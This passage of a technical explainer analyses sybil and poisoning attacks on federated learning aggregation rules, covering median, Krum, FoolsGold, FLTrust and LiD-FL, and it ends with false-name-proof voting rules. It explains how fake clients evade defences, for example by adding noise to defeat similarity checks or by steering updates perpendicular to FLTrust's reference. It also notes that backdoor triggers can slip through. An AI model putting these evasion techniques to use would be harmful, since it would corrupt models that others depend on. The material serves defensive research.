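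Under plain averaging, the first attack became much more successful once the sybils outnumbered the honest clients that held 1s. Only one honest client did, so two sybils were enough. The median and the trimmed mean were also inadequate as the number of sybils grew, even though nine sybils are still a minority against ten honest clients.

The differences between the honest clients probably explain this. As in the earlier one-digit example, nine of the ten lower the weights that lead from bright pixels to the output "7", and the tenth raises them. Adding nine sybils that also raise these weights creates a majority of ten to nine, so the median rises. Fewer sybils may be enough, because the classifier picks the digit with the highest output, and the attack works if "7" falls more slowly than "1". The trimmed mean was at a further disadvantage because it discarded only 10% or 20% of the values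 at each end, while nine sybils make up 47% of the clients.

Multi-Krum did especially badly, although the researchers set f, its expected number of attackers, to the exact number of sybils. It scores each update by its total distance to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and removes the f updates with the highest totals. With ten honest clients and f sybils, that is always eight neighbours. When nine sybils train on the same images, the eight nearest neighbours of each can be the other sybils, which gives them totals close to zero. Updates from honest clients with different digits lie far apart, so Multi-Krum removes nine of the ten.

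A minority of sybils can also decide when training ends. Many servers stop training once the updates become small or the validation error stops falling. Fung and colleagues used five sybils to keep ten honest clients training indefinitely, both under averaging and under Multi-Krum set to tolerate only two attackers. To look less suspicious, the attacker could gradually shrink the sybils' updates and let training finish at a time of the attacker's choosing.

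### How FoolsGold looks for sybils

Fung and colleagues proposed a defence called FoolsGold, which doesn't need to know the number of sybils. It relies on the assumption that sybils with a shared goal send more similar updates than honest clients do. In each round, the server takes five steps:

1. It adds up all the updates that each client has sent so far. Random variation between rounds partly cancels in this history, while a steady goal accumulates.
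2. It computes the cosine similarity of every pair of histories, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular, whatever their lengths. Parameters that strongly affect the model's output count for more.
3. It "pardons" honest clients that happen to resemble a sybil. If client j's highest similarity to anyone, $v_j$, exceeds client i's, $v_i$, the server multiplies i's similarity to j by $v_i/v_j$.
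4. It gives each client a weight of one minus its highest remaining similarity, then rescales the weights so that the largest is 1.
5. It replaces each weight α with ln(α/(1 − α)) + 0.5, cut off at 0 and 1. At the standard setting, this logit step turns weights below about 0.38 into 0 and weights above about 0.62 into 1.

Suppose two sybils have a similarity of 0.95 to each other, and an honest client has a similarity of 0.3 to one of them and 0.2 to the other. Pardoning multiplies the honest client's similarities by 0.3/0.95, which reduces the higher one to 0.09. The honest client's weight is then 0.91, and each sybil's is 0.05. After rescaling and the logit step, the honest client has a weight of 1 and the sybils have 0.

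The last step, the logit, matters most when there are many sybils. Without it, 990 sybils with a weight of only 0.01 each would count about as much as ten honest clients. Fung and colleagues ran an attack with these numbers, and FoolsGold stopped it. When they removed the logit step, the attack succeeded.

FoolsGold also worked when honest clients had similar data. In tests with five sybils, fewer than 1% of the targeted images were mislabeled as the overlap in clients' data varied from one class per client to a uniform mixture. FoolsGold did worst against a single attacker, because it detects sybils by the similarity of their updates. Adding Multi-Krum with f = 1 defended against this attack.

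The researchers also attacked FoolsGold, their own defence, by having two sybils add opposite disturbances to their updates. The disturbances make the updates look different but cancel when the updates are summed. The attack succeeded when FoolsGold compared all parameters, but failed when it compared only the most important 10% or less. When it compared only around 1% of parameters, however, honest clients began to look like colluders.

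Sybils can also compute how similar they are to one another and send poisoned updates only when that similarity is low. If they do so in a quarter of the rounds, the adversary needs about four sybils to match each honest client that opposes it. FoolsGold therefore raises the number of sybils this attack needs but does not prevent it. It also has to recognise each client from round to round, and Fung and colleagues point out that sybils can leave and rejoin under new names.

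### Fake clients that see only the global model

The attack of Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, needs no training data at all. The adversary picks a useless model w′, for example one with random parameters, and every fake client pushes the current model w towards it by sending

$$\lambda\,(w' - w),$$

where λ is a large number. The target stays the same throughout training, so the pushes add up. In their tests, 1,000 honest clients trained models to recognise digits, items of clothing and types of shopper. Cao and Gong measure the attack by the number of fake clients per honest client, which is the sybil ratio.

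With ten fake clients, a model trained by plain averaging did no better than random guessing. The median and the trimmed mean held up better, but the attack still cut their accuracy substantially. On the shopping data, it lowered the trimmed mean's accuracy by 32% with 100 fake clients and 49% with 250. Two simpler attacks, random noise and reversing the model's latest change, lowered its accuracy by at most 4% with 100 fake clients. Cao and Gong suspect that the effects of those attacks partly cancelled out because their direction changed from round to round.

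The trimmed mean lost this much even though the server knew the number of fake clients and discarded that many values from each end. A large λ puts all the fake values for a parameter at one end, so the server discards them all. But it also discards the same number of honest values from the other end, which shifts the average of the rest. For normally distributed honest values, 100 fake clients shift it by about 0.20σ and 250 by about 0.42σ. A plain median should shift somewhat less, by 0.13σ and 0.32σ according to the bias curve.

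These small shifts add up because the shopping model has about 718,000 parameters. If the noise is equally large on all of them, a shift of 0.20σ on each moves the whole update by about 165σ, in a consistent direction for 500 rounds. Making λ larger stopped helping the attack beyond a certain point because, once the fake values lie outside the honest range, moving them further out doesn't change the median. It also made little difference whether the server used every client in each round or only 1% of them.

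Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, tested the same attack directly against the coordinate-wise median. They divided the CIFAR-10 photographs unevenly among 1,000 clients and drew 25 clients at random in each of 2,000 rounds. They also tested real clients that an adversary had taken over, and a hybrid in which the adversary takes over one or a few real clients and uses their images to generate synthetic data for many fake ones. The table shows the best accuracy that the model reached under the median:

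| Malicious share of all clients | Fake clients without data | One real client, the rest fake | Real clients only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49.0% (112 fakes) | | 33.1% (100 clients) |
| 20% | 32.8% (251 fakes) | 13.3% (249 fakes) | 10.6% (200 clients) |

Random guessing gives 10% accuracy on this task. Averaging with a loose limit on the length of updates reached 83.7% without an attack. However, part of the gap may come from the median itself, which can do poorly when clients' data differ.

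With 112 fakes in the pool, the adversary almost never gets a majority (13 of the 25 places) in a round, so a minority of fakes caused the drop to 49.0%. With 251, it has roughly an even chance of getting a majority at least once in 2,000 rounds. If that first happened late in training, the table wouldn't show the resulting loss of accuracy, because Mozaffari and colleagues record the best accuracy from any round.

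Taking over one real client made a much bigger difference than the number of identities would suggest. With about 250 identities, accuracy fell to 32.8% when the adversary had no data and to 13.3% when it had data derived from one client. The number of identities determines how far the adversary can move the median on each parameter, and knowledge of the honest updates helps it choose the direction.

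Synthetic data also made fake clients more damaging to Multi-Krum. Without data, 112 fakes reduced its accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points. With 25 clients per round and few attackers, a fake needs many honest updates close to its own to get a good score, and an update that points toward a useless model has none nearby. When Mozaffari and colleagues gave 110 fakes synthetic data generated from one real client's data, accuracy fell by 35.2 points.

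### Ten simulated hospitals

The preprint by Tertulino and colleagues reports the fullest test of a median with sybils below, at and above parity with honest clients. They split the records of one hospital system among ten simulated hospitals, whose death rates ranged from 0.11% to 10.5%. Real hospitals would also differ in how they record cases and whom they treat. The model was trained to predict deaths in hospital from seven variables, such as age, insurance and number of diagnoses. Training lasted 50 rounds, and 2, 5, 10 or 15 sybils joined in round 10. Each result below averages three or five runs, which is enough to show a collapse but not a small difference between defences.

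The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model gives a patient who died a higher risk score than one who survived. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Without an attack, averaging reached 0.874 and the median 0.893. Averaging did worse mainly because its models slowly deteriorated in two of the five runs, and the median reduced this deterioration.

In the simplest attack, all the sybils sent the same random vector. Two lowered averaging to 0.826, and five lowered it to 0.568, with large differences between runs. The median still reached 0.892 with five.

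Five sybils against ten hospitals can move each parameter only between the third and eighth of the ten honest values, and moving the parameters in a random direction usually has little effect on the predictions. An adversary that chose the direction carefully might do much more damage with the same five sybils. Tertulino and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks understate how weak the robust rules are. They also did not test any number of sybils between five and ten, although nine could have moved every parameter to the edge of the honest range.

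### What happened at ten against ten

With fifteen identical sybils, the median returns their vector. A model with those random parameters had an average AUC of 0.418, which varied widely from run to run. With ten sybils, the median's AUC was exactly 0.500 in every run, because the model gave all patients the same score. Tertulino and colleagues attribute both failures to the median adopting the sybils' values. This can't fully explain the result with ten, because the model would then have performed like the random one.

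A tie rule that takes the lower of the two middle values would explain the difference, and the trimmed mean can be used to test this. In this experiment, it discards at most 49% of the values from each end. With 20 values, it discards nine from each end and averages the two that remain, which gives the same result as a midpoint median. But the trimmed mean didn't produce constant scores, and its AUC fell below 0.5, as one would expect from a model that moves about halfway to the random vector in each round.

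Taking the lower middle value as the median lets through the sybils' large negative numbers but not their large positive ones. If honest parameters lie near zero, the average parameter is then about −0.4. This can make every unit in the second hidden layer output zero, so every patient gets the same score. The honest hospitals can't repair this because their gradients for the hidden layers are also zero. Taking the upper middle value would instead have let through large positive weights, which tend to switch units on.

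The researchers used PyTorch, whose standard median function returns the lower of the two middle values. They don't state which rule their coordinate-wise median follows, so this explanation is an inference, but the lower value fits both results better than the midpoint does.

### Noise that helps against one defence and hurts against another

FoolsGold gave no weight to sybils that sent identical vectors, starting from their first round, and kept the AUC at 0.888 even with fifteen of them. To avoid this, the adversary can add independent noise to each sybil's vector. If the shared vector has a standard deviation of 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of σ, the expected similarity between two sybils is 1/(1 + σ²). The table gives the AUC with ten sybils. The third column is an estimate that assumes the lower-middle rule and honest parameters close to zero.

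| Noise σ | Similarity between sybils | Parameters pushed below the honest range | Median | Krum | FoolsGold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 0.500 | below 0.5 | 0.888 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 44% | 0.500 | 0.893 | 0.893 |
| 0.3 | 0.92 | 32% | 0.500 | 0.896 | 0.893 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 9% | 0.792 | 0.897 | failed |

With ten sybils against ten hospitals, strong noise weakens the attack on the median because the sybils can drag a parameter below the honest range only if all ten of their values lie below it. At σ = 1, this happens for about one parameter in eleven, because the shared value has to outweigh each of ten noise terms of the same typical size. For most of the others, at least one sybil's value falls on the wrong side of the range, and the median stays among the honest values.

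Krum recovered with much less noise. With ten sybils and ten honest hospitals, each client's score included nine neighbours from its own side and one from the other. Krum selected identical sybils because the distances between them were zero, but a noise level of 0.1 was enough to spread them out more than the honest hospitals.

FoolsGold failed for the opposite reason. The hospitals were all learning to predict the same outcome, so their updates were more alike than those of sybils with a similarity of 0.5. If the honest clients have a similarity of 0.9, for example, their weights are 0.1 and the sybils' are 0.5. Rescaling turns these into 0.2 and 1, and the logit step then reduces the honest clients' weights to 0. Five sybils were enough, although they were a minority of the clients. Their share of the total weight rose from about one third in round 10 to all of it by round 26, and the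 AUC fell to 0.464.

FoolsGold compares whole histories, so an adversary has to choose the noise with some care. If the sybils repeated the same shared vector but drew fresh noise each round, the noise would average out, and their expected similarity would rise from 0.5 to 0.9 after nine rounds. They can avoid this by keeping each sybil's noise fixed or by also changing the shared vector each round.

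### Sybils with flipped labels

Random vectors are unlike anything a hospital would send. In a more realistic attack, each sybil trained the current model on 5,000 real patient records with the outcomes reversed, so that survivors counted as deaths. This requires an adversary with access to suitable data. The average AUC was:

| Defence | 5 sybils | 10 sybils |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.741 | 0.250 |
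| Median | 0.883 | 0.186 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.879 | 0.191 |
| Krum | 0.889 | 0.113 |
| Norm clipping | 0.737 | 0.202 |
| FoolsGold | 0.893 | 0.892 |

An AUC of 0.186 is worse than the AUC of the constant scores that the median produced under identical sybils. The model had learned the task backwards, and reversing its ranking would have given an AUC of 0.814. When ten sybils move a parameter in the same direction, they need only one hospital's update to go the same way to outvote the rest, and with such uneven data there will often be one. The median therefore did slightly worse than averaging, in which large updates from honest clients can partly offset the sybils.

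FoolsGold resisted the attack because the sybils all learned the same false pattern and sent similar updates. Their combined share of the weight stayed below 4%. Sybils that combined flipped labels with individual noise might have evaded the defense, but Tertulino and colleagues did not test that combination.

*Robust Federated Learning for execution time-based device model identification under label-flipping attack* (Sánchez Sánchez, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues, 2021) tested the median without sybils. The federation learned to tell models of Raspberry Pi computers apart by how fast they ran a function. The median was one of the two best defences against participants with flipped labels, but here too its performance dropped sharply once more than half of the clients were malicious.

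### Limits on the length of updates

Norm clipping, which shortens any update longer than a set limit before averaging, protects against sybils that send oversized vectors. In the hospital experiment, the limit was the median update length in each round. The lower-middle rule kept the AUC at 0.880 with ten identical sybils, but it fell to 0.435 with fifteen. Clipping did little against even five sybils with flipped labels, because their updates were of ordinary length.

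A fixed limit doesn't depend on how many sybils join, but the server has to choose it well. Cao and Gong tried a range of limits together with a trimmed mean on the clothing images. The best accuracy under their attack was 68%, compared with 85% with neither an attack nor a limit. Tighter limits stopped more of the attack but also shortened the honest updates, so the model learned less.

Mozaffari and colleagues found the same conflict on CIFAR-10. Without an attack, accuracy was 78.9% under a strict limit of 0.5 and 83.7% under a limit of 2. With 112 fake clients, accuracy under the strict limit fell to 52.5%. Honest updates shrink as a model approaches its best state. After about 1,500 rounds they were shorter than the limit, while the fake clients still sent updates of the full permitted length.

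## What any aggregation rule can do without knowing who is who

Every defence in these experiments failed against at least one attack. A better rule might help while honest clients outnumber sybils, but once there are as many sybils as honest clients, no rule can reliably find the honest answer from the updates alone.

### Two worlds with the same updates

Suppose 100 phones train a keyboard to suggest spellings. Their owners are British, so for the parameter that favours "colour" over "color", each phone sends a value near +1. An adversary adds 100 sybils, downloads American text and trains each sybil on a different part of it. The sybils follow the training procedure exactly and send values near −1.

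Suppose instead that the owners of the real phones are American and the adversary has downloaded British text. The server again receives 100 values near +1 and 100 near −1. An anonymous rule depends only on the updates, so it gives the same output in both cases.

Let a be the honest mean in the first world, b the honest mean in the second, and g the output. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|g-a\| + \|g-b\| \;\ge\; \|a-b\|,$$

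so in at least one world, the output misses the honest mean by at least half the distance between a and b. Nothing in the argument limits that distance, so no anonymous rule can limit its error.

The same holds for a whole training run. Both worlds start from the same model and produce the same updates, so they have the same model after every round. A rule that picks one of the two groups at random will pick the sybils half the time.

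The adversary doesn't need to see any honest updates, and the sybils lie only about whose data they hold. With 900 sybils, the adversary can imitate nine different populations of 100. Including the honest clients, there are then ten populations, any of which could be the honest one. If they are far apart, a single output can be close to the right answer for only one of them.

With fewer sybils (s) than honest clients (h), a similar argument gives a finite lower bound of s/(h − s) on any rule's robustness coefficient κ. Suppose s clients send 1 and h clients send 0. If the h zeros are the honest values, their variance is zero, so a rule with a finite κ has to return 0. But the honest clients could instead be the s that sent 1 and h − s of those that sent 0. The honest mean is then s/h and the variance is s(h − s)/h², so returning 0 gives a squared error of s/(h − s) times the variance. That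 ratio is 1 with 50 sybils per 100 honest clients, 9 with 90 and 99 with 99. With 100, both possible honest groups have zero variance but different means, so no rule can have a finite κ. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, state s/(h − s) as a universal lower bound for robust rules.

### Which assumptions matter

Permanent client names and a full record of updates do not by themselves let the server tell honest clients from sybils. The records could be identical whether clients 1 to 100 are honest and clients 101 to 200 are sybils, or the other way round. FoolsGold uses such records, but it relies on sybils' updates being more alike than those of honest clients, and here both groups are equally varied. To tell the two cases apart, the server needs outside information about the names, such as whether each is backed by a credential that is hard to obtain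 twice or a deposit that a cheat would lose.

The argument also assumes that the server has no information that rules out either population. If the honest mean is known to lie within a distance R of zero, the server can limit its error in each round, for example by norm clipping, but the errors can still add up across rounds.

The sybils only need to send updates that the server can't rule out, and a server that never sees client data can't rule out much. They don't have to match any real population. Doing so could be difficult in practice, since a hundred convincing sets of hospital records are harder to find than American text.

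The server could also leave the model unchanged instead of choosing, as some voting rules fall back on a default outcome when there is no clear winner. The adversary could then stop training but not steer it.

### How close existing rules come to the limit

When there are fewer sybils than honest clients, rules differ in how many sybils it takes to make them fail and in how far sybils can shift the result before that. The table gives estimates for 100 honest clients with data from one source and a model with many parameters, where the noise in each parameter is independent, normal and equally large. Under these assumptions, honest updates all lie at nearly the same distance from their mean, and the table gives shifts in multiples of that distance. The estimates assume the server knows the number of sybils, except for the fixed 10% cut.

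| Rule | Shift with 10 sybils | With 50 | With 90 | Sybils needed for an unlimited shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean, 10% cut from each end | 0.18 | no limit | no limit | 12 |
| Trimmed mean, cut equal to the number of sybils | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.75 | 100 |
| Krum | 1.10 | 1.73 | 4.6 | 99 |
| Geometric median | 0.10 | 0.58 | 2.06 | 100 |
| Coordinate-wise median, midpoint rule | 0.13 | 0.67 | 1.64 | 100 |

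With 11 sybils, the trimmed mean with a fixed cut has 111 values per parameter and discards 11 from each end, which is enough to remove every sybil's value. With 12, it has 112 values but still discards 11 from each end, so one sybil's value stays in the average, and the adversary can make that value as large as it likes. A 20% cut fails at 26 sybils.

Krum's original guarantee requires n > 2f + 2, where f is the number of attackers, so with 100 honest clients f must be below 98. Krum, like Multi-Krum, compares each update with its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, which is always 98 here. If 99 sybils send the same vector, each has 98 neighbours at distance zero, so Krum picks that vector wherever it lies. With only 98 sybils, each one's neighbours must include an honest update, which limits the shift to about 14 times the usual distance.

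Bareilles and colleagues analyse a version of Krum that counts one more neighbour, and prove that its error stays finite up to 99 sybils. Krum does badly even with few sybils because it returns a single client's update, including all its noise. Multi-Krum averages several clients' updates. Bareilles and colleagues give the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust. With 10 sybils, they bound its squared error at about 2.5 times the variance of the honest updates, compared with 6.5 times for Krum.

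In the geometric median, every client pulls the output towards its own update with the same force, regardless of distance. A hundred identical sybils all pull in the same direction, while the honest clients pull in slightly different directions and partly cancel out. The output therefore lands exactly on the sybils' vector, and the adversary doesn't have to guess any honest value, as it would have to with a midpoint median.

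### Guessing the number of attackers

Krum and the trimmed mean need an estimate of the number of attackers, f̂, in advance. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, work out what a wrong estimate costs. If f̂ is too low, training can diverge. If it is too high, the average squared length of the honest gradient can stay at or above

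$$\frac{\hat f}{h-\hat f}\,G^2,$$

where G measures how much honest clients' gradients differ. The true number of sybils doesn't appear in this formula, so the server pays for a high estimate even when nobody attacks. With 100 honest clients and no sybils, the cost is at least 0.11G² for an estimate of 10 and 0.96G² for an estimate of 49.

The proof uses f̂ clients whose best model is −1, while the best model for everyone else is 0. A rule designed to tolerate f̂ attackers has to end training at 0, because the f̂ clients could all be fakes that behave exactly like honest clients. It therefore also ends at 0 when the f̂ clients are honest, even though the best model for the honest clients as a whole is then −f̂/h.

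Chen and colleagues also trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with 16 clients and a trimmed mean that discarded f̂ values from each end. In half of the runs, four of the 16 sent random vectors. The table shows accuracy:

| f̂ | No attackers, very uneven data | No attackers, fairly even data | Four attackers, very uneven data | Four attackers, fairly even data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6% | 80.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
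| 3 | 51.9% | 78.3% | 11.5% | 25.7% |
| 4 | 48.5% | 77.9% | 54.6% | 75.8% |
| 7 | 43.4% | 77.9% | 43.7% | 74.0% |

Underestimating the number of attackers by one, as three instead of four, ruined the model even though the attackers didn't coordinate. If their random values are much larger in magnitude than the honest ones, discarding three values from each end removes all four unless all four fall on the same side. That happens for only about one parameter in eight, but those parameters were enough to cause the failure.

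Discarding seven of 16 values from each end gives the midpoint median, so the last row shows how the coordinate-wise median performs. Using the median avoids the risk of underestimating the number of attackers, because it always discards enough values to handle the largest number that any rule could survive. With very uneven data and no attackers, discarding that many values makes it score 22 percentage points lower than plain averaging.

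When identities are free, any estimate f̂ of the number of malicious clients puts the server at a disadvantage. An adversary who knows or guesses f̂ can register f̂ + 1 sybils. If the server raises f̂ in response, it loses accuracy in every round, while the adversary only has to register a few more sybils. Even sybils that behave well can do harm, because a server that raises f̂ when it sees many unfamiliar clients will discard more of the unusual but honest data.

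### A small clean dataset on the server

*FLTrust* tells the two worlds apart by giving the server some data of its own. In Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, the server collects a small "root dataset", typically 100 examples, and trains on it each round to get its own update g₀. It then compares each client's update gᵢ with g₀ using the cosine similarity cᵢ, and computes

$$g = \frac{1}{\sum_j \max(0,c_j)} \sum_i \max(0,c_i)\,\frac{\|g_0\|}{\|g_i\|}\,g_i.$$

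The server gives no weight to clients whose updates point away from its own update. It rescales all other updates to the length of its own, so sybils gain nothing by sending huge vectors.

In a CIFAR-10 test with 20 malicious clients out of 100, the median's error rate rose from 25% without an attack to 75% under an attack designed for the median. FLTrust's error rate rose from 18% to 20% under an attack designed for FLTrust, by an adversary who knew everything, including the server's own update. On a version of MNIST with evenly distributed data, FLTrust kept the error rate at 4%, no higher than plain averaging's without an attack, even when 60% of the clients were malicious, or 150 per 100 honest clients.

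The clients' data helped. On a less even split of MNIST, a model trained only on the server's 100 examples had an error rate of 21%, compared with 5% for FLTrust. Cao and colleagues also prove a bound on the error that holds for any number of malicious clients. The bound depends on the size of the server's dataset and the number of parameters, not on the number of honest clients, so it doesn't show that honest clients improve the model.

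The formula guarantees less than those results suggest. The output can never point away from the server's update or be longer than it, but sybils can still steer the output in any direction perpendicular to that update. Suppose there are 900 sybils and 100 honest clients, and every update has a cosine similarity of 0.5 to the server's. The sybils have 90% of the weight. If they all choose the same perpendicular direction and the honest clients' perpendicular parts cancel, the output moves 0.5 times the length of the server's update in the server's direction and 0.78 times that length in the sybils' direction.

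So at nine sybils to one honest client, FLTrust should keep the model moving in a direction that fits the server's examples, but the adversary can influence any behavior those examples don't cover. A hidden pattern that triggers a wrong answer would probably not appear in them. Cao and colleagues tested an attack of this kind, and it succeeded at most 3% of the time, but only 20% of the clients were malicious and the attack was not designed to defeat FLTrust.

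An unrepresentative root dataset makes matters worse. If it contained no sevens, an honest client with only sevens might score zero because its update pointed away from the server's, while sybils that suppressed sevens would score well. Cao and colleagues tested root datasets with too many examples of one class, and report that FLTrust works as long as the root data do not differ too much from the clients' data. They mention that Google had employees type on its keyboard to create such a dataset. But employees may not write like other users, and the server can't check this without seeing what those users type.

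Chen and colleagues object that a representative sample may resemble the private data that federated learning is supposed to keep on clients' devices. Later methods aim to rely less on trusted data or honest clients. *FedGuard* (2025) claims to work with much less trusted data than earlier methods, even when honest clients' data differ greatly. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that requires only an honest server with trusted data and one honest client, with no estimate of the number of attackers.

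### Using clean data only where clients disagree

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) describes two ways to learn when less than half of the data are real. In semi-verified learning, the learner also has a small amount of trusted data. In list-decodable learning, it may return several answers, at least one of which should be good.

A method in the semi-verified tradition comes from Liu, Huang and colleagues, in *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*. Like other estimators from high-dimensional statistics, it first removes gradients that lie far out in directions with suspiciously large variance. In the directions that still vary most, the server relies on its own clean data. Everywhere else, it averages the remaining client gradients. With M clean examples, N examples per client and an honest share α, the error is of the order of

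$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\alpha}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{M}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\right),$$

where σ limits the noise of a single example's gradient in any direction. This is the best possible order under the paper's assumptions, which include that all clients and the server draw data from the same source.

With nine sybils per honest client, α is 0.1, so the attack multiplies the error by about 3.2 relative to a federation without sybils. The formula applies when the adversary adds sybils. If it instead chooses which existing clients to take over, the second term grows by another factor of 3.2, because the adversary can pick clients whose removal distorts the honest average.

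The error grows with the number of parameters, d, unless the number of clients is at least on the order of d/α, where α is the honest share. For a million parameters and an honest share of 10%, that is roughly ten million clients.

In experiments with 500 clients, 400 of them malicious, and 50 clean examples on the server, the method generally outperformed earlier methods that also use clean data. Its advantage grew with the number of parameters in a linear model. But the attackers only sent random noise or flipped the signs of their gradients, so it is unclear how the method would do against sybils that imitate another population.

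### Returning several models

If the server has no trusted data, it can still keep several models and let someone else choose. With nine fake populations and a real one, it would need at least ten. Liu, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *LiD-FL*, turned this idea into a training algorithm. The server keeps a list of q models, and each round works as follows:

1. The server picks one model and one client at random and sends the model to the client.
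2. The client trains the model on its own data and returns an update. A sybil can return anything.
3. The server applies the update to a copy of the model and adds the result to the list, which now has q + 1 models.
4. Every client receives the list and votes for one model. Honest clients vote for the one with the lowest loss on their own data.
5. The server deletes the model with the fewest votes.

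Sybils can't delete a model that enough honest clients support, even though they have most of the votes. Suppose 100 honest clients and 900 sybils vote on 11 models. If the honest clients all vote for the same model, it gets 100 votes. To delete it, the sybils would have to give each of the other ten more than 100 votes, but their 900 votes are only enough to give each one 90.

If the honest clients agree, the adversary generally needs about q sybils per honest client to keep the best model off a list of q models. For a list of one, this is the familiar limit of one sybil per honest client. With 100 honest clients, the adversary needs another 100 sybils for each model added to the list, so a list of ten no longer protects against 1,010 sybils. The server therefore still needs to know in advance roughly how many sybils to expect.

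But the margin is small. With 900 sybils and a list of ten, the best model survives if 91 honest clients vote for it. If ten of those 91 choose another model, the sybils can raise the other models to 91 votes each and eliminate the best one. A list of 20 would need only 48 honest votes, but training would be slower and every client would have to be sent more models.

The convergence theorem guarantees progress only in rounds where the server happens to pick both the best model on its list and an honest client. With nine sybils per honest client and a list of ten models, each has a one in ten chance of being picked, so progress is guaranteed in only one round out of 100. The theorem's upper limit on the final error is also 100 times what it would be with a single model and no sybils.

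Liu and colleagues tested LiD-FL with 35 clients, 21 of them malicious, on images of handwritten characters. Under the most damaging of six attacks, a small neural network reached 71% accuracy with LiD-FL and 1% with the coordinate-wise median. On CIFAR-10, LiD-FL stayed above 50% under five of the attacks, while none of the other methods reached 30%. The experiments went up to 80% malicious clients, or four attackers per honest client, so they do not cover a ratio of nine to one.

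These accuracies are for the best model on the list, which someone still has to identify. The server can't ask the clients to vote, because the sybils would outvote the honest clients. Liu and colleagues suggest that each client test the models on its own data and choose one based on the results. A hospital with thousands of patient records could do this, but a new phone would have no typing history to test on. A server with suitable test data could choose for everyone, but this requires the same kind of trusted data as FLTrust.

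Choosing by local data also requires honest clients to largely agree on what a good model is. The theorem assumes that their data come from one source, and Liu and colleagues leave differing data to future work. If each of ten equal groups of honest clients held images of only one digit, their votes might split ten ways, and no model would get close to 91 of the 100. Even clients with similar data could prefer a model with a hidden trigger, because it may do as well as a clean one on every test they can run.

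## Median voting when one person can cast many votes

Voting theorists have also studied how extra identities affect a median, but the cheaters they study want a particular result, whereas attackers want to do damage. Suppose five people vote on the temperature of their shared office. Their favourites are 18, 19, 20, 22 and 24 degrees, and each person wants the thermostat as close to their favourite as possible. If they adopt the median vote, they set the thermostat to 20.

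### Why lying doesn't help but extra votes do

The person who wants 24 gains nothing by voting for 30, because the median stays at 20. Voting for 15 would lower the median to 19. As Chan, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021) explain in *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Problems*, a voter can move the median only by voting on the other side of it, and that moves it away from what the voter wants. Rules under which nobody can gain by lying are called strategyproof. The mean is not strategyproof, because a single voter who knows the other votes can move it to any value.

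Now suppose this person can vote under several names. Two extra votes for 24 raise the median to 22, and four raise it to 24, because this person then has five of the nine votes.

A voting rule is false-name-proof if no one can get a result they prefer by lying or using several identities instead of voting once and honestly, whatever the other voters do. Every false-name-proof rule is therefore also strategyproof, meaning that no one can gain by lying under a single identity. The median is strategyproof but not false-name-proof.

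### Rules that survive extra votes

In 1980, the economist Hervé Moulin described all the strategyproof rules for votes on a line that treat voters alike and are efficient, meaning no other result would be better for someone and worse for nobody. With n voters, each such rule adds n − 1 fixed "phantom" votes to the real ones and takes the median of all the votes. If half of the phantoms are at minus infinity and half at plus infinity, they cancel out and the result is the ordinary median. If they are all at minus infinity, the result is the lowest real vote.

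Todo, Iwasaki and Yokoo (2011), in *False-name-proof Mechanism Design without Money*, proved which of these rules are also false-name-proof. They are the ones that put every phantom at the same point α, whatever the number of voters:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{med}(x_1, \dots, x_n, \underbrace{\alpha, \dots, \alpha}_{n-1}).$$

The result is α if there are votes on both sides of it, and otherwise the vote closest to α. With α at 21 degrees, the office stays at 21 as long as one person wants it cooler and another wants it warmer. Voting under extra names doesn't help because each name also adds a phantom vote for α. Under the ordinary median, the new phantom votes go to opposite extremes and cancel out, so the extra votes keep their full effect.

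Choosing the lowest vote, often called the leftmost rule, is the case where α is minus infinity. It sets the office temperature to 18. The person who wants 24 could add a thousand votes without raising the result, because the vote for 18 would still be the lowest. Extra votes can only lower the temperature below 18, which nobody wants.

The drawback of the leftmost rule is that it gives most voters a worse result. The median minimises the total distance between the result and the voters' favourites. In the office example, that total is 9 degrees under the median and 13 under the leftmost rule. The gap can be much larger. If one person wants 0 and 99 want 1, the leftmost rule picks 0, for a total distance of 99, while the median picks 1, for a total of 1. Todo and colleagues show that, with n voters, the leftmost rule's total can reach n − 1 times the minimum, but no more.

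No other false-name-proof rule does much better, even if it picks the result partly at random. With one voter at 0 and another at 1, at least one of them must have an expected distance of 0.5 or more from the result. Suppose it is the voter at 1. If 98 more people who want 1 join, that expected distance can't shrink, because otherwise the first voter could have invented those 98 people. The 99 voters at 1 therefore have a total expected distance of at least 49.5, although picking 1 would have given a total distance of 1 across all 100 voters.

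A false-name-proof rule can't give much weight to the number of votes an option receives, because a cheat can inflate that number with fake identities. In *False-Name-Proof Facility Location on Discrete Structures*, Todo, Okada and Yokoo (2019) use their earlier theorem that any efficient, false-name-proof rule of the kind they study can be replaced by one that ignores duplicate ballots, without making any voter better or worse off. The replacement rule's outcome depends only on which options received at least one vote.

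They also show that often no such rule exists when people vote on more than one question. Suppose there are two questions, each with the options 0, 1 and 2, and voters prefer results that are fewer steps from their favourite. Three people vote for (0, 2), (1, 1) and (2, 0). Taking the lowest vote on each question is false-name-proof, but it gives (0, 0), which is two steps from every voter's favourite. This is inefficient, because (1, 1) would be just as good for the first and third voters and is the second voter's favourite. On a three-by-three grid or any larger one, no rule is both efficient and false-name-proof.

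### When one owner has several true locations

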